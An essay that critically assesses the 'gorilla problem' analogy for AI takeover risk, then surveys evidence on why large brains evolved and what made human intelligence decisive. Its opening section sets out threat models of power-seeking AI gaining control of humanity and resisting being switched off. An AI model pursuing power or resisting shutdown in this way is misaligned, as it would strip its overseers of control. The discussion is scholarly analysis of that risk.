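# Human Evolution as an Analogy for AI Dominance

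## The argument from human dominance to AI dominance

Human evolution is a common analogy in debates about what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) became more capable than people. Humans, chimpanzees and gorillas share ancestors, and for most of their history none of the three had much say over the others. Today humans decide how much forest the other two keep. Many writers credit human intelligence with that power, and infer that machines of greater intelligence could come to hold the same power over humans. The inference goes by two names, the "gorilla problem" and the "second species argument". Reduced to its steps, it runs:

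1. Humans control the fate of other species.
2. They do so because of their intelligence.
3. AI may come to exceed human intelligence.
4. So AI may come to control the fate of humans.

The word "may" keeps the conclusion modest. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), a 2024 AI Impacts reference page by Katja Grace and two colleagues, gives a much stronger conclusion. In that version, the arrival of a "species" with superior cognitive abilities ends human control of the future, and most of the future's value is lost. The claim about lost value needs a further premise about what the new species would want, which the history of apes can't provide.

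### From Turing to the gorillas

The worry that AI will take control predates the comparison with apes. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) treats that forecast as a natural response to the problem of how humans can keep power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. He reasons that humans face this problem because intelligence gives them power over other species and they will build systems with superhuman intelligence.

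In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. A machine with greater general intelligence would put humans in the gorillas' place, though Bostrom noted that humans have the advantage of making the first move. In 2015 remarks excerpted by AI Impacts, he asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had never flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this better. The chimpanzee example is weak evidence, though, because chimpanzees never formed a plan to stop humanity and so never tested human foresight.

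The name "gorilla problem" comes from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, he writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that as a result gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

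A year later, in *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) called it the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs well across a broad range of tasks.) He wrote that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at the tasks that keep humans in control, and don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo thought this argument plausible but vague, and replaced it with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and they will gain control of humanity's future.

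The second and third of Ngo's claims have no counterpart in the bare argument. Everyone knows that humans have goals and that these seldom include the welfare of gorillas, but anyone applying the argument to machines has to show that both claims hold for them. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo tries to show this from the way developers build AI. He expects goal-directed behaviour because many training environments reinforce it, and bad goals because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping a machine's goals are inadequate. He concedes that AI development and human evolution "aren't fully analogous" but keeps the comparison because humans are the best available example of general intelligence.

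Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Human control over other species is also limited, and it is debatable whether intelligence best explains it. He therefore bases his own case on a separate hypothesis, that capable planners tend to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it above 10%, though neither figure measures the strength of the analogy with human dominance.

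By January 2024 Carlsmith had reduced the second species argument to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the reaction "That's scary." He keeps it as an intuition pump, a picture that makes a worry vivid without proving it. People have since used the image of a rival species to express rather different worries. In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned of "a new artificial species of superintelligences" in a post that CBS News quoted in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In that sentence the species obeys a handful of people, so the danger he describes is a concentration of human power, which the gorilla analogy does not help us understand.

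### Intelligence, dominance and some terms from machine learning

In this argument, intelligence means the ability to learn, plan and solve problems across many kinds of task. The breadth matters because a narrow skill, such as a calculator's arithmetic, doesn't give control over others. AI researchers often prefer Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". But if intelligence is the ability to get what one wants, then the claim that the more intelligent party gets its way is already partly true by definition, and the comparison with gorillas adds little. A reader of *AGI safety from first principles* made much the same objection in the comments, asking for a definition that leaves open whether being smarter leads to better outcomes. Carlsmith avoids this problem by listing abilities (planning,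 learning, communicating, deducing, remembering) and expressly leaving out "achieving objectives".

Dominance is the power to decide what happens to others, whatever they want. It differs from ability, numbers and long survival. Bacteria outnumber every animal and have been around far longer, but they don't decide what happens to other species. Russell defines power similarly, as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". He defines an intelligent machine as one whose actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, so the two definitions differ only in the clause about others. A machine might be excellent at achieving its objectives when nobody interferes and still lose to people who do. The argument therefore needs Premise 2 to get from intelligence to power.

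Russell rejects the idea that AI and human intelligence can be compared on a single scale. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program, so he thinks there will be no single moment when machines overtake people. Carlsmith's alternative is more useful for the argument. He asks whether a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion.

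Carlsmith and Russell both think premise 3 is likely in the long run. Carlsmith points out that the brain has physical limits. It must fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock runs about ten million times faster. These figures make it hard to believe that the human brain is at any natural limit of intelligence, though speed alone is not intelligence. Russell adds that there is an economic incentive, calculating that using general-purpose AI to raise everyone to a respectable living standard would create income with a present value of $13.5 quadrillion, far more than anyone now invests in the research.

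The comparison with brains uses the terms training, inference and compute. Today's leading AI systems are models, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. *Training* sets those numbers. Software compares the model's output with data, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, to predict the next word in a passage of text. *Inference* is running the trained model, such as to answer a question. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes. A developer pays for training before the model is useful, and for inference each time someone uses it.

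### The human timeline

The dates below are approximate, and the older ones are the least certain. The dates for the two splits come from a Scientific American report on the gorilla genome. Such estimates depend on the assumed mutation rate of DNA, and some are millions of years younger.

| Event | Time before present |
|---|---|
| Gorilla lineage splits from the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees | 10 million years |
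| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 6 million years |
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million years |
| Marked brain growth in the genus *Homo* begins | 2 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years |
| Farming | 12,000 years |
| Industry | 250 years |

Farming takes up the last 0.2% of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and industry about 0.004%. Russell notes that world output per person rose roughly tenfold between 1820 and 2010. Large brains began to evolve well before the table's first row, and apes already had large brains for their body size when the human lineage began. A review in The New York Review of Books puts the brains of chimpanzees and australopithecines (early hominins, or species on the human side of the split) at about a third the size of ours, but more than three times the size expected for a mammal of their body size.

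### Three claims under one name

People who invoke the gorillas may be making any of three claims.

One version of the argument, made by Turing, Bostrom, Russell and Ngo, is that the more intelligent party ends up in control. This claim is about the outcome and not its timing, so it could be true even if machines took centuries to overtake people.

Another version of the argument concerns the course of events, in which intelligence brings little reward for a long period and then rapid dominance. Edoardo Campanella moves from the first version to this one in a 2024 column in the Taipei Times. He writes that humans developed much bigger brains, "leading to effective world domination", and at some point crossed a threshold beyond which no other primate could compete. AI might cross one too, he argues, and nobody would know in advance where it lay. But the timeline fits badly with a simple step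 from brains to domination. Early *Homo sapiens* already had brains of about modern size more than a quarter of a million years before farming began, and there was no further jump in brain size in between.

If the second claim carried over to AI, a long run of unimpressive results would offer no reassurance. A similar opinion piece, Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023), remarks that four or five million years ago no one would have suspected what small-brained, apelike ancestors would lead to. But it also draws a gradualist lesson from evolution. The gene regulation, cell adhesion and signalling that multicellular life needed arose bit by bit, and the piece argues that AI will more likely work its way into existing companies than spring up as a separate robot civilisation. Whether AI brings a similar surprise or a slow build-up depends on why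 the human delay happened and why it ended.

The remaining claim is that more intelligence appears once it requires fewer resources. Brains use a lot of energy, and if that kept most animals from growing larger ones, then a fall in the price of machine intelligence should bring more of it into existence. Russell, Bostrom and Ngo don't need this claim about quantity. It could be true while the other two claims are false, or the reverse. Cheap intelligence might spread through millions of obedient tools that never control anyone, and a single very expensive machine might take control while intelligence in general stayed scarce.

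### How to test the analogy

An argument from analogy infers that two cases alike in some respects are also alike in another. The inference depends on whether the shared features cause the inferred one. Sharks and dolphins have similar streamlined bodies, which reduce drag, so if sharks meet little drag in the water, one can infer that dolphins do too. The same resemblance is no basis for inferring how dolphins breathe from the fact that sharks have gills, because a streamlined body doesn't determine how an animal breathes.

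Applied to AI, the test rules out much of what makes the comparison feel compelling. Humans were once newcomers and machines are newcomers now, but that is a surface likeness, as is the fact that both "learn" or can hold a conversation. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Mike Brock (2026) asks which properties of the animal people are attributing to the software, and how anyone established them. He thinks the gorilla gives the listener a picture of helplessness but leaves out the part that matters, which is what the machine can accomplish and how that becomes power over people who may oppose it. This seems right about the slogan but less fair to Ngo and Carlsmith, who set out to supply the missing part.

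The cause of human dominance is hard to identify. The usual method is to look for cases where the supposed cause is present but the effect is missing. Carlsmith provides one: chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but do not control them. So either intelligence brings control only beyond some threshold, or it must be combined with something else, such as knowledge that builds up over generations. Carlsmith suspects that a single human without tools or education would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. A simple comparison of species won't separate these factors, because only one surviving species holds this kind of power, and it has a large brain, language, skilled hands and inherited knowledge.

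The three claims also depend on different causes carrying over from human evolution to AI, so evidence for one may be no evidence for the others. The claim about the outcome requires that machines can acquire whatever gave humans control, and more of it than humans have. The claim about the course of events requires that whatever first held humans back, and later stopped doing so, also operates in AI development. The claim about cost requires that intelligence was rare among animals because of the resources it takes, and that it is limited in machines for the same reason.

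Differences between the cases also matter only if they affect the cause of dominance, so it is irrelevant that computers are made of silicon unless silicon affects that cause. A more serious difference, which Carlsmith ranks above the example of the mice, is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape many parts of the process that produces AI. Steering could change the outcome by changing the AI's goals, but it weakens the analogy only to the extent that it works. Carlsmith adds that whether this control will be adequate is a further question. Russell doubts that it will be under current methods, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly, and a highly competent machine could do great harm in pursuing a goal that humans gave it.

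## Why large brains rarely paid

If intelligence is as useful as the gorilla argument supposes, the small brains of most animals need explaining. Larger brains do seem to bring some advantage. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that link them with better escape from predators and, in most mammals and birds, with longer lives. Larger-brained species are also more likely to survive when people release them somewhere new. Yet for a given body size, warm-blooded vertebrates have brains about ten times as large as cold-blooded ones, and even close relatives can differ a good deal. Van Schaik and his colleagues conclude that drawbacks must limit brain size in some lineages where a larger brain would be useful.

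Natural selection favors traits that increase fitness, an organism's expected number of surviving descendants. A larger brain spreads only if the additional brain tissue increases fitness more than the same energy and time would if used elsewhere, for example to produce more offspring.

### The energy budget

An adult human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Bone makes up about 15% of body weight but uses only 5% of the energy, according to The Conversation. *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, a 2018 review, attributes most of the brain's energy use to pumping ions (charged atoms), which keeps nerve cells ready to signal. This pumping continues whether or not a person is thinking hard, so the brain keeps using energy during sleep.

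In an adult who uses 1,500 to 2,000 kilocalories a day at rest, the brain uses 300 to 400 of them, or about 15 to 20 watts. A brain a third of the size, like a chimpanzee's, would use roughly 200 to 270 fewer kilocalories a day if it used energy at the same rate per gram. A wild animal with the larger brain would have to find the equivalent of an extra modest meal every day.

When a brain needs energy matters as well as how much it needs. An animal short of food can grow more slowly or delay breeding. According to van Schaik and colleagues, it can't reduce the energy supply to its brain, and an interruption generally does lasting harm to the brain's development and performance. So the worst season of the year may limit brain size more than the average season. Alpine populations of two kinds of rodent, *Peromyscus* and *Otomys*, have smaller brains than populations lower down, and *Counter-gradient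 variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* suggests that the difficulty of supplying oxygen and fuel is the reason.

### How humans met the energy cost

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the best-known answer, the expensive-tissue hypothesis. Humans seemed to use an ordinary amount of energy at rest for their size, so if the brain used more, some other organ had to use less. Aiello and Wheeler suggested the gut, which is smaller in humans than expected for a primate of our size. They estimated that the smaller gut saved almost as much energy as the larger brain used in excess. They also suggested a cycle in which better brains helped our ancestors find better food, which needed less digestion and so allowed a smaller gut, freeing more energy for the brain.

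Ana Navarrete, van Schaik and a third colleague tested the idea in 2011 on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They corrected for fat-free body mass, since fat adds weight but uses little energy. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports that larger-brained species did not have smaller guts, or less of any other organ that uses a lot of energy, though they did tend to carry less fat. *Physical Activity* treats this as a refutation. The result is strong evidence against a general rule for mammals, but one lineage could still have made a trade-off that mammals on average did not. In Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* (2011), Aiello welcomed the data and said there might be no single answer. She thought a smaller gut, more body fat and the way humans move could all have contributed.

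Studies of fish have given the hypothesis more support. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues found in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (2014) that cichlid species with bigger brains have smaller guts. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (2015), Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues studied guppies bred for large or small brains and found that the large-brained guppies had markedly smaller guts. This is better evidence of causation than a comparison of wild species, because the breeders changed brain size and could observe the effect on the gut. The large-brained guppies were no more eager to feed than the small-brained ones and did not digest their food any better.

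In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (2024), Bezerra, Helle and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off within humans, which they say nobody had done before. They scanned 70 young women of South Asian ancestry and estimated that more investment in the brain meant less in muscle and other organs. The estimate was −0.41, but its 95% interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, so the data are also compatible with no effect. They left out the gut because it moves too much to scan well, so Aiello and Wheeler's version of the hypothesis remains untested in living people.

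In *Catching Fire* (2009), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking let our ancestors get more energy from food with less chewing and digesting, and that this change produced *Homo erectus* about two million years ago. Cooking would also be one way to get by with a smaller gut, so the two hypotheses are compatible.

The main difficulty for Wrangham's idea about cooking is the dates. Some anthropologists think cooking fires became common only about 250,000 years ago, when hearths and burnt bones appear across Europe and the Middle East. By then brains were already close to their modern size. Old campfires leave few traces, so the lack of earlier evidence isn't conclusive. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) also reports an experiment in which mice got no more energy from cooked meat than from raw. That result doesn't settle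 the value of cooking starchy tubers, which were also part of the early debate over Wrangham's idea.

Any energy saved by having a smaller gut would have to cover more than a larger brain, because humans also reproduce faster than other apes, live longer and move about more. *The aorta in humans and African great apes, and cardiac output* calls this combination the "human energetic paradox". In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that humans use more energy in total. They gave humans and apes water containing rare isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen. As *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* (2025) explains, the body loses the hydrogen only in water but loses the oxygen in carbon dioxide too, so comparing the two losses gives a measure of energy use. The sample was 141 humans, 27 chimpanzees, 11 orangutans, 10 gorillas and 8 bonobos, according to The Scientist's *Study: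 Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains*.

With body size and activity accounted for, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Even the smallest difference would supply the extra energy a human brain needs and leave some for faster reproduction. Much of the difference came from a higher resting metabolic rate, which contradicts the premise that had led Aiello and Wheeler to look for energy savings. Aiello still praised the work for bringing the earlier ideas together.

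*Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) compares each species' energy use with the value expected for a mammal of its size, fatness and climate. A score of 1 means that the species uses as much energy as predicted. Chimpanzees scored 0.96 for total energy use, but 1.48 at rest and only 0.49 for activity, so they seem to offset their high resting energy use by moving very little. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, scored 1.42 in total, 1.64 at rest and 1.24 for activity.

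The chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries, where they had little need to move. But even if wild chimpanzees were 50% more active, their activity score would reach only 0.74. The Hadza's resting rate is less certain, because Yegian and colleagues estimated it from an equation. They attribute the human increase partly to sweating, since an animal can't use more energy than it can shed as heat. They also note that humans carry at least three times as much body fat as chimpanzees, so humans don't fit well with the trade-off between brain and fat that Navarrete's team found.

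A larger energy budget requires more food. *How humans evolved to be 'energetically unique'* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) reports researchers' suggestion that high resting and active metabolism together let hunter-gatherers get the food they needed while growing bigger brains. On this view, physical activity brought in the food that fuelled the brain. Better food, cooking and a smaller gut could all have helped, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

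A brain's energy use may depend on more than its size. In *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition* (2023), Castrillon, Epp and colleagues scanned 30 people to measure glucose use and brain activity at the same time. For a given amount of signalling, networks in the frontal and parietal cortex used up to 67% more energy than networks for sensing and movement. The researchers link the difference to neuromodulators, slow-acting chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that regulate faster signals. An earlier imaging study, *Correspondence between cerebral glucose metabolism and BOLD reveals relative power and cost* (2019), also found that networks for more complex functions used more energy relative to their activity.

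The Conversation took the 67% to be the extra energy use of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that grew most in human evolution, and inferred that the energy use of human brains rose at an accelerating rate. This goes beyond the data, which compared networks within the neocortex, since the neocortex includes the main areas for sensing and movement. Regions that expanded more since the split from chimpanzees do tend to use more energy per gram, but the correlation is weak (0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match) and only just statistically significant.

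The human brain as a whole uses about as much glucose as Castrillon and colleagues would predict for its size from data on ten mammals. In those data, energy use per gram falls slightly as brains get larger, so tripling a brain's size would raise its total energy use only about 2.6 times.

### The cost of time

A brain is of limited use until it has learned something, and an animal can die while still learning. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks and prospects of advanced AI, made this point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument depends on external mortality, the risk of death from predators, disease or famine that an animal's own learning does little to reduce.

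Shulman's example is a small mammal or lizard with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If the period is three months, a thirty-month education takes ten times as long as a three-month one, but only one animal in 1,024 would survive to complete it. Shulman says the extension therefore reduces the benefit by a factor of 1,024. Strictly, the factor is 512, because half the animals would die during a three-month education too, but this is still far more than the tenfold increase in time.

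A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Let *T* be the time an animal spends learning, *B(T)* the benefit of that learning to an animal that survives, and *m* the death rate. The chance of surviving for time *T* is e^(−mT), so the expected benefit is:

B(T) × e^(−mT)

The best *T* is the one that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

B′(T) / B(T) = m

Here *B′(T)* is the rate at which the benefit is still growing. Learning stops being worthwhile when another month of it would increase the benefit by a smaller percentage than the percentage of animals that die in a month. The same is true if survivors keep the benefit for the rest of their lives, because with a constant death rate *m*, their expected remaining life is 1/*m* however long they spent learning.

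Now suppose that *B* = *T*^0.5, so that four times as much learning brings twice the benefit. Then *B′/B* is 0.5/*T*, and the best learning time is 1/(2*m*). A half-life of three months corresponds to a death rate of 0.231 a month, which gives about two months of learning:

| Months of learning | Share still alive | Benefit to a survivor | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
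| 2.2 (the best) | 61% | 1.47 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 25% | 2.45 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 6% | 3.46 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 5.48 | 0.005 |

After thirty months, a survivor gets nearly four times the benefit it would have got at the best stopping point, but so few survive that the expected benefit is only 0.6% of its peak. With a death rate of 1.2% a year, the same formula puts the best stopping point at about 42 years of learning.

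These numbers are illustrative. The square root is an assumption, and no human childhood lasts 42 years. The model leaves out the energy that learning takes and the offspring an animal forgoes by delaying reproduction, both of which would shorten the best learning time. It also treats the death rate as constant, although young animals are usually in more danger than adults. The useful result is that halving the death rate doubles the best learning time if the benefit grows as any fixed power of *T*.

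The formula also implies that making everything an animal learns ten times as valuable would not change the best *T*, because the ten cancels out of *B′/B*. Longer learning becomes worthwhile only if the later months add proportionally more than they used to, for instance because there are skilled adults to learn from.

Large-brained species tend to live longer, as the model predicts. But intelligence may itself help animals live longer, so the correlation is only a weak test of the model. Shulman thinks humans had the right starting conditions for large brains because they were large, long-lived animals with language and technology. He contrasts this with training an AI model, where the cost rises almost in proportion to the number of chips used.

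### Parents and births

Young animals have to meet a large brain's demands for energy and time together. A growing brain uses energy long before it can help the animal find food. In mammals, a young animal's brain is also larger relative to its body than an adult's, and it uses more energy per gram because it is forming and pruning connections. The young animal must also practise and play, which takes more energy, while it is inexperienced and low in the social order. van Schaik and colleagues argue that the young of most large-brained birds and mammals could never support their own brains, and that the shortfall grows with brain size. They call this the "bootstrapping problem". Their solution is parental provisioning, which includes egg yolk, milk, food and warmth.

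Birds provide some of the best evidence. Chicks that find their own food from the start, as ducklings do, hatch with well-developed brains but end up with smaller adult brains for their body size than chicks that parents feed in the nest. Van Schaik and colleagues cite a study of 1,176 bird species in which longer provisioning went with larger adult brains. The usual links between brain size and group size or lasting social bonds practically disappeared once that study controlled for provisioning.

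Mammal species have larger brains when others help the mother feed or carry the young. Help from fathers has a stronger effect than help from other group members, perhaps because it is more dependable. Sharks and rays that nourish their young beyond the yolk also have larger brains than those that don't, although this doesn't hold for the largest species.

All of this evidence is correlational. Cleverer parents may be better at feeding their young, so large brains may be a cause of provisioning as well as a result of it. Van Schaik and colleagues accept that causation probably runs both ways and that most standard methods don't allow for this.

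In the mortality model, parents that protect their young lower *m* during the years of learning. An unpublished analysis of 18 primate species, which van Schaik and colleagues describe as preliminary, is consistent with this. Young primates in larger-brained species were more likely to survive to the age of first reproduction, even though they took longer to reach it. But the care still burdens the parents, and larger-brained species tend to mature later and have fewer young. Humans are a partial exception. Yegian and colleagues estimate that the gap between human births is half that of chimpanzees, which a larger energy budget would help explain.

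Childbirth is another constraint, because the mother's pelvis limits the size of the head at birth. An adult brain can be much larger. Patel skips over this distinction in the interview with Shulman when he remarks that if human brains were twice the size, the mother, the child or both would die without a caesarean section. Newborn humans and great apes have brains less than half the adult size. Growing the rest after birth avoids the limit set by the pelvis, but leaves parents with a dependent infant whose brain still needs a great deal of energy.

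### A close balance in humans

Patel also asked why, if intelligence is so powerful, evolution didn't make everyone as clever as the cleverest people alive. Shulman replied that the advantages and disadvantages of more cognitive ability seem to have been close to balanced, even in recent history. For most of that history, infectious disease killed a very large proportion of people, and energy used by the immune system could save a life directly. Famine made disease deadlier, and people who needed less food were more likely to survive it. Muscle also needed energy, and throwing a spear harder could make a big difference to what a hunter brought home, however well he planned.

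Shulman estimates how much cognitive ability a doubled brain would add and how much energy it would use. Among living people, brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.25 to 0.3, and the standard deviation of brain size (a measure of how much people typically differ) is about 10%. He counts a doubling of brain size as roughly eight standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.25, that would raise cognitive ability by two standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the top 2 or 3%. The brain's energy use would rise from 20% to 40% of the body's present resting total. But the estimate extends a modest correlation far beyond the range of normal human brains, and it assumes that size causes the ability. It is more useful for showing how much more energy a larger brain needs than for predicting what a doubled brain could do.

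Harmful mutations are a less visible problem. They appear in every generation and damage every system in the body, and selection removes them faster the more they reduce survival or reproduction. Shulman argues that if resistance to malaria mattered more to survival than slightly greater intelligence, selection would have cleared mutations that weakened resistance before those that impaired the brain. Some mutations that harm the brain could also have spread because they sat close to a useful gene, such as one that helped people digest the foods that came with farming.

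He adds that if a little more intelligence had been hugely valuable, there should be signs of strong and rapid selection for it, and he doesn't see them. The lack of any further jump in brain size after early *Homo sapiens* is consistent with this. *Metabolic changes in schizophrenia and human brain evolution* (2008) suggests that the human brain may run very close to its metabolic limit, because two million years left little time to make a larger brain efficient. The paper offers this conjecture to explain why disturbances of brain metabolism might impair human thinking.

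Large brains could still be quite useful even if a slightly larger one would have brought little net benefit. Selection tends to enlarge a brain until a further increase would do about as much harm as good, so the same close balance should exist in mice. Humans reached that balance at a much larger brain size than chimpanzees did, which suggests that something had made larger brains more useful, probably the knowledge people could learn from one another. Dominance over other species can't have been the reason. As Shulman points out, evolution has no foresight, so the power that came with farming and industry could not have favoured larger brains in the hominins who first evolved them.

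## What made human intelligence decisive

There are three competing explanations for humans' advantage. Humans may simply have more neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals. Their brains may be better organised, and so process information with better algorithms. Or the advantage may come from cumulative culture, knowledge that people pass on and improve until no one could have invented it alone. All three could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about elephants, whales, Neanderthals and lost explorers.

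### More neurons

Elephants and some whales have much larger brains than humans, so brain size alone can't explain what made human intelligence decisive. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks the number of neurons might. Her laboratory dissolves brain tissue into a soup of loose nuclei and counts them under a microscope. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells, as she explained to Muehlhauser (2014) in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*.

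Some animals pack neurons more tightly than others. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel reports that ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 35 times larger, but a primate brain only 10 or 11 times larger. She calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain because its average of about 86 billion neurons is roughly what she would expect in a primate brain of that size. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the human figure could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, though even 61 billion is well above the gorilla estimate.

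If neurons are what matters, ability should depend on their number, whatever the size of the brain. The African elephant was a good test because its brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, and Herculano-Houzel predicted that it would have fewer neurons. It has 257 billion, three times as many as a human. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, perhaps including the fine movements of the trunk. The elephant's cerebral cortex is twice the size of ours but has a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits ability. She may be right, but she narrowed the hypothesis after seeing the result, so the result doesn't count as a successful prediction.

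Whales may not fit the view that cortical neurons are the most direct predictor of ability. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used a different counting method, which samples thin slices of brain, and estimated that long-finned pilot whales have over 37 billion neurons in the neocortex. That is more than in any mammal studied until then, including humans, who have about 16 billion. Researchers who use the soup method predict only about 3 billion for the same whale, based on counts in related animals. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) accepts that the higher figure, if true, would overturn the view. One could reply that whales can't do much with their neurons because they have no hands, but that would mean neurons alone did not make human intelligence decisive.

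Shulman relies on Herculano-Houzel's work for what he calls a "brute force story". When Patel asked whether the many fairly clever animals that never reached human intelligence were a sign of a hard step in between, Shulman thought not. Humans have a larger brain than chimpanzees and a longer childhood in which to train it, which he compares to a larger AI model with more training. But he thinks neurons were only part of the cause, because language and technology made the larger brain worth having. A neuron count also can't explain the long gap between the appearance of modern-sized brains and the start of farming.

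### Better-organised brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the algorithms their brains run. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he reasons that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus* fourfold had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. But food, long childhoods and difficult births could also have kept brains from growing quickly, which weakens the argument.

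Yudkowsky also explains why better algorithms might lead to larger brains, even though a more efficient brain can do the same work with fewer neurons. If a better algorithm makes each additional neuron more useful, selection will favour more neurons. He compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it in total. But a growing stock of knowledge to learn would also have favoured larger brains, so we can't tell from the growth of hominin brains which of the two caused it.

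Anatomical evidence for reorganisation is mixed. The prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, according to old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann (cited in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*). But Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons during human evolution (Neuroscience News, *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, 2016). Both findings could be right, because Brodmann measured the region's size and Herculano-Houzel's team counted its neurons.

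Muehlhauser asked Herculano-Houzel about an analysis by Smaers and Soligo, in which the component most closely tied to brain size explained only about 26% of the variation in primate brain structure. She saw no conflict with her view, because some regions can grow relative to others while each keeps the usual primate relation between its size and its number of neurons. On this account, a human brain could be both scaled up and somewhat rearranged.

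None of these measurements reveals an algorithm, because two brains could have regions of the same size and still process information differently, just as identical computers can run different programs. Differences among people support Yudkowsky better. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than the average scientist of his day, apparently without a brain even twice the usual size. This suggests that something other than size matters a lot, though education and circumstances could explain some of the difference.

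### Knowledge that no individual could invent

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson and the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich think that what humans learn from one another matters most. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (1996), Boyd and Richerson point out that the same kind of brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari desert, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay. Each people has its own tools and skills, and no other animal lives in so wide a range of habitats. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, the three argue that culture's advantage is that it produces useful tools much faster than genetic evolution does. Until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited cognition and no cultural learning.

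If they are right, clever people should do badly where they lack local knowledge. Henrich's evidence comes from stranded explorers. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 men into the forests of Darien in Panama, where the Cuna people lived well. After their fishhook broke, the men couldn't catch fish, and they got sick from eating poisonous plants and animals. Six died of starvation or poisoning before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the others. In *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich tells Patel about explorers in Australia who lost their camels. The camels could smell water from a mile away and detoxify their food, and many feral camels now live in central Australia.

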